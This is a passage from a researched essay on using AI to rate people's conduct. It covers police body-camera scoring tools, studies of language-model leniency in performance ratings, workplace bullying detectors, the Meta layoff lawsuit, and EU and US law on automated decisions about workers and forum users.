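Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the Arizona research, has also given money to Truleo and to local governments that wanted to use Truleo's tools. It discloses this, and the study reported a non-significant result on professionalism, the quality Truleo is supposed to improve. Even so, a replication without this connection would be more convincing.

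### When officers learn the formula

Truleo automatically emails officers to congratulate them on a highly professional encounter, or on staying composed with an angry person. White found that officers were "acutely aware" of what they could say to get one of these emails. Some officers in Adams's trials said they were deliberately following the software's rules.

This creates a problem for the Aurora and Richland results, because the same software gave the feedback and measured the improvement. An officer who tells a driver, "I stopped you because your left brake light is out," has explained the stop clearly in ten words. The officer could pass the 25-word mark by saying instead, "The reason I'm stopping you today is that I was driving behind you just now and I noticed that your left brake light is not working at the moment," but the driver would learn nothing useful from the extra 19 words.

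The problem is more serious for Richland than for Aurora. Fewer threats and insults are an improvement even if officers change only to raise their scores, although they might express contempt in ways the software misses. Longer explanations are an improvement only if they help the person listening.

Adams wonders whether it matters if officers' attitudes haven't changed. It probably matters little to the driver, who benefits from hearing a clear reason for the stop whether the officer was being considerate or trying to get a better score. But it does matter to anyone who uses the scores to compare officers. Once some officers have learned what raises their scores, a high score may show only that an officer knows how to get one, and a courteous officer who speaks briefly could rank below one who talks at length.

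Some evidence supports encouraging officers to explain themselves. Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist at Stanford, and colleagues used AI to help analyse nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland. Their model could predict from roughly the first 45 words the officer spoke whether the stop would end with the driver handcuffed, searched or arrested. Stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. However, officers may give more orders when they already suspect something serious, so this doesn't prove that adding an explanation would have prevented the arrest. The officers also weren't trying to earn points from a program, so the pattern may not hold for officers who are.

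Officers' opinions alone can't show whether the software helps. In a separate experiment with Draft One, Adams's team found that about half the officers believed it helped them write reports faster, but the department's records showed no time saved. In a stronger test, the encounters would be rated by drivers or by observers who don't know which officers got feedback.

### Software and trained observers

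*Artificial intelligence in police research* comes close to that test, although it used a different product. The researchers had already run a randomised trial of de-escalation training for police in Virginia Beach, in which trained observers watched hundreds of body-camera clips and recorded specific behaviours. They then gave the same footage to TrustStat, which analyses speech, language and images and scores officers on respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. TrustStat had no information about which officers had received the training.

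The table shows how three of its scores correlated with what the human observers recorded. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Human observers' record | AI score for respect | AI score for calm | AI score for tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer tried to start a personal conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Officer repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
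| Officer showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, between repeated commands and respect, is modest. Its square is about 14%, which is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. Human observers' mistakes also lower the correlations, so TrustStat may be somewhat better than the figures suggest. But several behaviours that the observers recorded had no apparent relationship with any of the software's scores.

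Both methods showed that the training had worked, but they showed different improvements. The human observers found that trained officers were more likely to start a conversation and less likely to repeat commands. TrustStat scored them as more respectful and calmer, with a better tone. These results are reasonable evidence that the software can detect a difference between groups of officers, but much weaker evidence that any one officer's score is right, because errors that cancel out across a group remain in an individual's score.

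TrustStat's clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when observers noted more empathy. A department that rewarded high clarity scores might therefore encourage what the training was meant to reduce. By contrast, Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, told ProPublica that an officer who only gives command after command is "headed down the wrong path". The two companies' systems could therefore rate an officer who gives many commands very differently.

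Polis Solutions makes TrustStat and also designed the training, so the company's software was evaluating the company's own course. The researchers asked how TrustStat calculates its scores, but Polis declined to explain, citing trade secrets. The researchers conclude that such tools are best used to find patterns that people then investigate.

### What happened during the encounter

A professionalism score based on an officer's words leaves out much of what the officer did. An officer can be polite during an unjustified search or curt while saving someone's life, so a fair judgment of the encounter also needs the video.

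General-purpose AI models often misread police body-camera footage. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labelled clips from a 185-hour collection, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The clips lasted one second, ten seconds or a minute. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%.

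The often-repeated figure that AI gets basic facts wrong in one case in four applies only to the best models. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, had trouble recognising a drawn weapon. Models make these errors partly because they learn largely from clear, well-lit and often staged video, while body-camera footage is blurred and shaky.

The models that Princeton Engineering names date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The study didn't test commercial police products, and Truleo bases its professionalism ratings on transcripts, so the 77% figure is not an estimate of Truleo's accuracy. The result does suggest that a department couldn't make up for what a transcript leaves out just by giving a chatbot the video.

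Chung argues that even 95% accuracy would be too low for this use. As with rare lies, most of the flags could be false. If officers drew a weapon in five of 1,000 clips, a model that was right 95% of the time, both for clips with a weapon and for clips without one, would flag about five real cases and 50 false ones. Reviewing those 55 clips instead of all 1,000 could still save a great deal of time. But putting every flag straight into an officer's record would do serious harm, because most of the entries would be false.

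Software may be more useful when it looks for a specific event that a person can check. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (April 2026) describes research into whether New York police followed the legal rules for stops and searches. Using language alone, the researchers could tell with over 80% accuracy whether a recording showed a stop. Reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops by watching a quarter of the footage, selected by language models. That is more than twice as many as they would expect to find in a random quarter. The reviewers still had to decide what each recording showed.

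### Praise, discipline and cancelled contracts

Alameda's police chief, Nishant Joshi, said he used Truleo mostly to praise officers. The software flags incidents in which an officer stays professional while a member of the public swears at them, and Joshi can send the officer a clip with a compliment. Praise is a sensible use for an imperfect score because a mistaken compliment does little harm. Joshi considered the system well worth the $36,000 a year it cost.

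ProPublica reports that the police department in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to go further, with supervisors screening for "professional and unprofessional officer language" and the software also detecting events such as pursuits, frisks and uses of force. A supervisor who sees a pattern of low scores might offer coaching or open an investigation. But an officer who mostly serves arrest warrants will give more commands than one who works in a school, so the supervisor would have to compare officers doing similar work.

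TechSpot's *Police departments are using AI to review bodycam footage* reports that police unions have sometimes stopped supervisors from disciplining officers based on video reviews, and that unions forced Seattle and Vallejo, California, to cancel their Truleo contracts.

The Seattle union learned of the software from news reports. Its president, Mike Solan, accused the department of spying on officers, but said the union didn't oppose Truleo itself and wanted to negotiate how the department used it. The department cancelled the contract in early 2023. Carter reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that civil libertarians and government officials questioned the decision. Weeks before the cancellation, a recording had captured a union official laughing and joking after another officer killed a young woman. The city council later set aside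 $250,000 for the software, but by September 2024 the department had not resumed using it.

The union's complaint about secrecy was fair. A ban on any discipline that begins with an AI review is harder to defend, because if the software leads a supervisor to a recording of an officer threatening someone, the recording is evidence regardless of its score. Limiting the software to praise would probably also lose some of the benefit, since unprofessional language fell most when supervisors delivered the feedback.

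Aurora stopped using Truleo in March 2024, when the city chose not to renew its one-year, $250,000 contract. The trial's results, which gave some evidence that the software might work, became public only months later. The contract had been contentious from the start. Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* reports that the civil liberties group feared the city could use the software to watch residents. The interim police chief who promoted it, Art Acevedo, had previously worked for Truleo. Acevedo told CBS News, in *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*, that the city saw no conflict because the discussions had begun earlier. The city's reason for not renewing the contract is unclear and may not involve either controversy.

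### Who can check the scores

Truleo also rates the people whom officers stop. The plan for the Arizona trial, in Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, lists scores for community members' "gratitude, risk, and noncompliance". An officer can look at a dashboard and dispute a rating with a supervisor, but a driver rated as ungrateful or noncompliant would probably never know about the rating.

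Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, evaluated Truleo's effects on civil liberties with support from Arnold Ventures. They see promise in software that could finally make use of the footage, but they object to leaving the police in sole control of it. They call for independent tests of the claimed benefits, democratic approval before a department adopts the software, and continuing public input into how it works. They also argue that the recordings are "civic data" that belong to the public, and that researchers and oversight bodies should therefore have wider access to them.

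Without that access, a department can choose what the software analyses. Tassone told Popular Science, in *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’*, that Truleo keeps no data after processing the audio. This protects the privacy of everyone recorded, but anyone who wants to check a score has to get the footage from the police. According to Princeton Engineering, most departments delete recordings after 90 days unless an investigation needs them. If a department keeps its scores for longer, the recording behind a four-month-old rating may no longer exist when an officer disputes it.

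## Office messages and performance reviews

Unlike police scoring software, which rates one encounter at a time, office managers usually have to sum up a year of someone's work in a single grade, and they tend to be generous. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compiles ten sets of company ratings on five-point scales. In each set, at most 2% of employees got the lowest grade and at most 8% got the second lowest.

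Rilke and Sliwka, two economists, tested whether a language model's ratings show leniency, meaning they are too high overall, or centrality, meaning they bunch in the middle of the scale. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three tasks. These ranged from rating chief executives, which has no objective standard, to rating people who typed out text from images, which has an exact one.

### Chief executives and job applications

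The model first rated the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It received only each executive's name and company. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it rated 61% of the executives "meets expectations", 37% "exceeds expectations" and only 0.4% below "meets expectations".

Most of the executives may really have met expectations, so Rilke and Sliwka also asked the model to place each one in a fifth of the whole group, from the best 20% to the worst 20%. About 100 executives belong in the worst fifth by definition, but the model put only one there. The researchers suggest that the model learned from text that flatters business leaders and avoids harsh verdicts. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

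When the model rated five executives in one prompt, the scores spread out more, but the average rose because the model gave more 4s and 5s. It still put only 0.8% in the worst fifth.

For the second task, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a specified quality level, from the worst fifth to the best fifth. In one weak application, the applicant has "used Excel a bit". A separate session of the model then rated the applications without being given the intended quality. The shares in this table are calculated from the study's breakdown of ratings by intended quality, and the average error is in grades.

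| Scale and format | Average error | Right grade | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, one at a time | 0.75 | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Ordinary labels, five at a time | 0.51 | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Fifths, one at a time | 0.68 | 42% | 58% | 0.2% |
| Fifths, five at a time | 0.53 | 56% | 28% | 15% |

Rating five applications together improved accuracy on both scales. With ordinary labels, the model gave the lowest grade to 1% of the worst applications when it rated them one at a time and to 41% when it rated them in groups of five. Rilke and Sliwka think a group gives the model something to compare each person with, so it relies less on a general expectation that people are fairly good. Psychologists have found that human raters also spread their scores more, and rate more accurately, when they compare people.

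The last row of the table should worry anyone who plans to use this method on employees. Combining fifths with groups of five cut the average error, but it raised the share of unduly harsh grades from almost nothing to 15%. The average error doesn't show this because it treats overly kind and overly harsh grades as equally bad. Ordinary labels in groups of five were about as accurate and produced far fewer unduly harsh grades.

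These figures are uncertain for two reasons. Nobody told the model that "meets expectations" meant the middle fifth, so some of the "errors" on the ordinary scale reflect a different definition of the term. The same model also wrote the applications, so when it rated a supposedly mediocre one too highly, the application may have been better than intended.

### Typists, and the best possible rating

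The third task reused an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, in which online workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each. A rater saw a worker's score on one random page and had to estimate the worker's score over all ten pages. The rater also knew that 780 workers had averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

With this information, the leniency disappeared. When asked to sort workers into fifths, the model put between 16% and 22% in each, even though it rated them one at a time. But when it used ordinary labels, it still gave 57% of workers "meets expectations". The model could place each worker relative to the others, but could not tell how high a score had to be to exceed expectations.

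On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's ratings followed a simple formula almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score,

which is the same as

rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page score − 42.5).

In effect the model started from the average worker and moved a little over halfway towards the page score. A worker who got three images right out of ten was rated about 36, not 30. This is sensible, because one page is a small sample and a low score is partly bad luck. The best weight to put on the page score is roughly

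k = variance between workers / (variance between workers + variance from luck).

The variance between workers is 15.5² ≈ 240. If each image is an independent try with a 42.5% chance of success, luck on ten images adds a variance of about 42.5 × 57.5 / 10 ≈ 244. That makes k about 240 / (240 + 244) ≈ 0.50, close to the model's 0.525. The model's ratings were also very close to the benchmark that Rilke and Sliwka calculated from the workers' real results.

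People had done the same task in the original experiment. On average they also gave the page score a reasonable weight, but individuals who saw the same score differed widely. They added 9.7 points when they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, which was worth about 19 cents to the worker. The model's ratings didn't change when a bonus was at stake. They were closer to the worker's true score than people's ratings were, by 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 points with one.

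### How far this carries over to conduct

The typing result is impressive, but the prompt contained every number the model needed. Rating how civil Ruth Keller has been this year is much more like rating a CEO. Nobody knows how civility is distributed in her office, and there is no count to check the rating against. If the CEO result is a guide, a model that rates all employees' conduct might give nearly all of them a 3, including a manager who bullies people.

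Nor would general leniency protect a particular employee, because a generous average can still contain a dialect penalty like the one in Törnberg's audit.

Rating people in groups is harder to justify for conduct than for performance. An employer with one promotion to give has to compare the candidates, but everyone in an office can follow a rule against abusing colleagues, and the least courteous member of a courteous team has done nothing wrong. Even if an employer wanted to sort people into fifths, a random group of five would contain exactly one person from each fifth only 3.8% of the time (5!/5⁵). A model that ranked each group from 1 to 5 would misgrade at least one person in the other 96% of groups.

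Rilke and Sliwka advise employers to give models objective measures and information about the whole workforce. Some of this could also help models judge conduct. In Keller's case, the company could count how many reminders other accountants send, or how often her colleague's figures arrived late. Those numbers would show whether her job explains the pattern in her messages, though they wouldn't settle whether "Fix it before noon" was rude.

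It is also harder to tell here whether the model judges better because the bonus doesn't affect its rating. A manager who goes easy on someone to protect their pay distorts the rating, but one who lets a sharp message pass because they know the employee's parent has just died may be judging the conduct more accurately than the model.

### Software that reads the office chat

Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, describes software that some employers use to look for bullying and harassment between annual reviews. It uses language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts. Vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay sell it as an improvement on keyword filters because it analyzes tone, context and patterns across thousands of conversations. It can flag anyone, but the obvious target is a manager who mistreats subordinates.

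Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that the software has two advantages over people. It can follow a manager's messages to several subordinates over years, and it covers exchanges that nobody else sees. A manager may be friendly to one employee and cruel to another, and neither employee would know how the other was treated.

The software can't detect anything that happens in person, so it has far more to flag from managers who put everything in writing, perhaps because their team works from home, than from a manager who shouts at people in a meeting room. Comparing the two would partly measure how they communicate. To adds that a harsh message may set a fair boundary, or be a joke between people who trust each other. He advises using the output to decide which cases people should look at first. He also advises asking vendors for false-positive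 and false-negative rates, ideally checked by someone outside the company and broken down by protected group; without those figures, an employer has only the vendor's sales claim.

Other tools analyse the sentiment of a team's Slack messages and emails. According to *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), they can show that a team's mood has dropped, but not whether the cause was the workload, the manager or a reorganisation. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner recommends also asking employees directly. If Keller's team has a bad month, Keller might be unpleasant or the team might keep receiving wrong figures, and the team could explain which.

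Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, calls such tools "listening" if the employer discloses them and reports only combined results, and "monitoring" if they are secret and lead to punishment. His example of listening, in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), is a company that tells staff it will extract general themes from a quarterly webinar's chat. The distinction is useful, but Qualtrics sells software for collecting employee feedback and has an interest in making some of these tools sound harmless.

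Combined results also protect people less than they seem to. Say that a dashboard gives Keller's team of five an average tone score of 4.0. Keller takes a month off, and the average for the other four is 4.3. If their own scores haven't changed and everyone counts equally, the manager can work out hers:

5 × 4.0 − 4 × 4.3 = 2.8.

An employer can prevent this by reporting only on larger groups and not publishing a new figure every time one person leaves or returns.

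Granger also believes that language models can now show how strongly employees feel about an issue and what they intend. Employees' words often show how strongly they feel, but intent is much harder to infer, for the same reason that models struggle to identify lies from statements alone. An employee who writes "I can't keep doing this" in the team chat may be about to resign or may just be frustrated with a task.

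### The Meta lawsuit

In July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used internal AI systems to choose whom to lay off. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The complaint, as summarised by Sellers (2026) in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, describes productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browsing, messages and email. It also lists an internal chatbot called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications, and AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

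The employees' main objection is that nobody paused these systems for people on medical or parental leave, so those people's scores fell while they were away. If this happened, it was a measurement error. Someone who scores 80 in every week they work, but is on leave for 13 of 26 weeks, averages 80 if the software ignores the weeks of leave and 40 if it counts them as zero.

The same mistake could raise or lower a conduct rating. Counting hostile messages would favour a person who had been on leave, while counting friendly or helpful ones would make that person look withdrawn.

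Meta denies that AI chose anyone. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a sworn statement that business leaders made the selections using neutral criteria such as job level, location, skills and past performance ratings. The plaintiffs lacked direct evidence to the contrary. Judge William Orrick observed that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*).

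On 17 July, Orrick refused to halt the layoffs, though he found that the case raised "serious questions". That is a lower standard than a likelihood of winning, and it doesn't mean he believed the allegations. At a hearing on 24 August, he said the evidence so far did not persuade him that the employees were likely to succeed. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick thought the claims probably belonged in private arbitration, where the employees could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

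The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that Meta let software pick people for dismissal, though it is better evidence of how hard it is for an employee to find out. Even if Doan's account is accurate, a machine's score could have affected who was dismissed, because past performance ratings were among the criteria and the complaint alleges that AI tools helped produce reviews. A leader could make every final decision personally and still rely on a rating that software had shaped months earlier. The plaintiffs haven't proved that this happened, and only Meta's records could show whether it did.

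The scores in the complaint concern productivity rather than civility, but they allegedly drew on messages and emails, which a bullying detector also reads. An employer that has collected this material for one purpose can easily use it for another.

### "Managers are biased too"

Employers who buy this software can point out that, without it, complaints about a bullying manager often come late or never, and the people who judge the complaints have favourites.

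The typing experiment supports the claim that models rate people with less bias than human raters do. People gave inconsistent ratings and inflated them when money was involved, and the model did neither. But in the experiment with chief executives, where there was no objective standard, the model was about as lenient as managers are. Conduct rarely has an objective standard either, so an employer who uses a model instead of a manager to judge civility may keep the leniency and add the model's errors about dialect or bluntness.

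The claim about late complaints is harder to assess. Dunham cites an April 2026 Harris Poll of more than 1,300 American workers, in which six in ten said they currently had a toxic boss and two-thirds said they had left a job because of one. Numbers that high suggest people use "toxic" for ordinary bad management as well as bullying. They also don't show how many workers had complained before they left. To's point about managers who treat subordinates differently is a better argument because it explains why a real pattern might stay hidden from everyone involved.

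Finding problems sooner helps only if someone deals with them, and employers already neglect much of what their staff tell them openly. Green reports figures from the survey company Perceptyx showing that 71% of employees said their organisation shares survey results, but only 51% said improvements followed. Those surveys cover working life in general, and a report of bullying may get a faster response than a complaint about the canteen. Still, a human resources office that is slow to act on signed complaints will probably respond slowly to alerts too.

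Monitoring can also reduce the information it is meant to collect. Robert Hurley, who studies trust at Fordham University, told Dunham that employees who trust their employer may accept the software as protection, while those who don't will see it as Big Brother. Distrustful employees may well move their frank conversations to private phones, and a workplace with a bullying problem is likely to have many such employees.

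An employer could test the claim about timing on its own archive by running the software on the messages that came before bullying complaints it has upheld, then checking how often and how early the software flagged the manager. It would also have to count the other managers the software flagged and look into a sample of them, because some may be unreported bullies and others may just write like Ruth Keller.

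## What the law requires before a rating is used against someone

Suppose a judge model labels two things Ruth Keller wrote as hostile. Her employer gives her a written warning for her message about the wrong figures, and a gardening forum suspends her account for a month over a comment she posted there. If she lives in Dublin, EU law gives her several ways to find out what happened and to object. If she lives in Chicago, she may have a discrimination claim against her employer but has almost no claim against the forum.

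### When a rating counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse.

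Keller's manager signed the warning, so the employer could argue that a human made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), weakens that argument. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA explained its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

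The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ couldn't have got a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court relied on a description of the facts in which a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court didn't specify how much reliance is enough. The comparison with SCHUFA is fairly strong if Keller's manager issues a warning after 95 of every 100 alerts, and much weaker if the manager does so after 40. Even the higher rate might not show reliance on the alerts, because they might have been right.

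SCHUFA also scored people for its own purposes, while a company that sells bullying detection might process messages only on the employer's behalf. If so, most of the duties probably fall on the employer, and the main issue is whether the employer's own decision was solely automated. The decision must also affect Keller significantly. A dismissal clearly would, but a written warning might not.

If Article 22 applies, Keller can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that this means an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The employer could disclose the instructions, scale and text it sent the judge model, but it probably couldn't explain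 why the model gave a 2 instead of a 3.

Some GDPR rights don't depend on Article 22. Keller can ask for a copy of her personal data, including the rating, and can add a statement to an incomplete record, for example that her colleague had twice promised by phone to provide corrected figures. Getting the label "hostile" corrected as inaccurate would be harder, because it is partly an opinion.

### The suspended forum account

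The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 17, the forum's operator must give Keller a clear and specific statement of reasons for the suspension. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or forum rule she allegedly broke, whether the operator used automated means, and how she can challenge the outcome. A message saying only that she "violated our community guidelines" wouldn't be enough.

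The Act allows software to make the first decision but is stricter about appeals. Under Article 20, Keller has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". If it rejects her complaint, she can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21, usually for free or for a small fee. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but she can still go to court.

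Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies, but they still have to give reasons. A company generally counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If the gardening forum is a small business, Keller may learn why it suspended her but have no guaranteed way to appeal to it.

Article 23 of the Act requires platforms to warn and then suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intentions. Considering the share gives some protection to people who post a lot. But the article doesn't cover legal posts, such as a curt remark about roses. When platforms enforce ordinary forum rules, Article 14 requires only that they do so diligently, objectively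 and proportionately.

It is less clear who owes these duties when a volunteer imposes the ban. The Act defines content moderation as something the service provider does, and a volunteer moderator is not the provider. Reddit's Rules Hub complicates this because volunteers choose the rule and the company's software applies it.

Keller could also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR against the forum, but a month's suspension from a gardening forum probably isn't a significant enough effect. It might be if she sold plants there. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for a user after X automatically made his account harder to find, and the court considered that he used the account for work.

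### The written warning at work

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats software for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. This description fits a judge model that rates office messages. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it.

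None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this category, which includes AI used in employment, according to National Law Review. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason for the postponement.

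The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the December 2027 date. An employer could therefore buy a bullying detector in November 2027 and keep using it under the old rules. It is unclear whether replacing the detector's language model would count as a significant change, but it probably should, because a new model can rate the same message differently. Public authorities, including police forces, have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

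Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The amendment didn't postpone this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that the right covers nothing until then.

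Article 4a of the amendment may already help testers. It allows employers and developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as workers' ethnicity to look for discrimination. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be adequate. To support this, they could cite the experiments on African American English, in which artificial dialect produced very different results from text that people had written. The article doesn't require them to test for discrimination.

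Keller would have stronger rights if she delivered meals through an app. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, whether or not they are employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and must answer any request for a review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

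EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law for now.

### Inferring emotions from text alone

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, breaking the Act's bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban probably wouldn't apply even if the software had labelled Keller "angry", because the software read only her words.

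*EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban's text doesn't mention biometric data, but another article defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses it, and the guidelines apply that definition to the ban for consistency. The table shows how this applies in an office.

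| What the software analyses | What it reports | Under the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The words of a chat message | "Angry" | Allowed by the ban |
| The rhythm of someone's typing | "Angry" | Banned |
| The sound of someone's voice | "Angry" | Banned |
| The sound of someone's voice | "Raised voice" | Allowed, unless used to infer an emotion |
| A transcript of a call | "Angry" | Unclear, probably allowed |

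An employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude", but the ban still applies only when the software uses biometric data. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a system that identifies the tone of "a certain article", which is quite different from judging the employee who wrote a message. However, the guidelines also exclude from the ban any system that infers emotions without biometric data, so this difference doesn't help Keller much.

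One can reasonably argue that the ban also covers systems that infer emotions from text. Lawmakers had defined a term that was limited to biometric data, but they used different words in the ban. They justified the ban by saying that such systems are unreliable and that workers have little power to object, and both reasons apply to text. But the Act's preamble links its concern about discrimination to emotion recognition from biometric data. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, bans platforms from processing any data on a worker's emotional state, biometric or not, which suggests that EU lawmakers knew how to write a wider ban when they wanted one.

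The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, but the question isn't settled. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the ban authoritatively. The July 2026 amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but its explanation of those changes doesn't mention emotions at work.

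Transcripts are a harder case because the software processes a voice to produce one, but then infers the emotion from the words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool meant mainly for transcribing meetings that can infer emotions as an extra feature.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers software that judges honesty from a voice. Wanting to deceive someone is closer to an intention than an emotion, and Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering intentions too, while the Future of Privacy Forum says the wording seems to leave them out.

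A system outside the ban can still break other laws. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had violated the GDPR and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data. The authority's reasoning about the weak position of employees could therefore also apply to written messages. A rating such as "uncivil" may not name an emotion, so even a wider ban might leave most conduct ratings to be regulated by the GDPR and the postponed high-risk rules.

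### The same two decisions in the United States

If Keller worked in Chicago, she might have no case against her employer, even if the rating was wrong. Most private employers in the United States can discipline or dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the reason isn't illegal. Union contracts can add protection, and public employees with job security, including many police officers, have more. Since *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), these public employees have been entitled to hear the charges and the evidence and to respond before they are dismissed.

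Her colleague who wrote "The figures wrong again" might have a better claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional race discrimination at work. It also covers disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a group even if nobody intended it to. The employee must first show that the practice caused such a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if this defence succeeds, the employee can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Dialect isn't a protected characteristic, so the employee would have to show a disparity by race.

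Suppose a company gives warnings to 24 of its 200 Black employees and 32 of its 800 white employees, which is 12% and 4%. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, and treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact. Here the favourable outcome is avoiding a warning:

88% / 96% ≈ 92%.

The company passes, although Black employees are three times as likely to get a warning. A significance test gives a different answer. If race made no difference, the gap of eight percentage points would have a standard error of

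√(0.056 × 0.944 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.018,

where 0.056 is the overall warning rate. The gap is about 4.4 standard errors, well beyond the two or three that courts often look for. An employer that checks only the 80% rule could therefore miss a serious problem.

In April 2025, an executive order made disparate impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. Employees can still sue because the rule remains in the statute, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the statistical analysis with less help from the government.

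Three states have gone further, in different ways:

- **Illinois:** Since January 2026, employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline, dismissal and other conditions of employment. State law also prohibits AI use that has a discriminatory effect in these decisions. It doesn't give Keller a right to an explanation or an appeal.
- **California:** Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 apply discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses to give notice before software replaces human judgment in decisions such as demotion, suspension and dismissal. A written warning isn't on that list.
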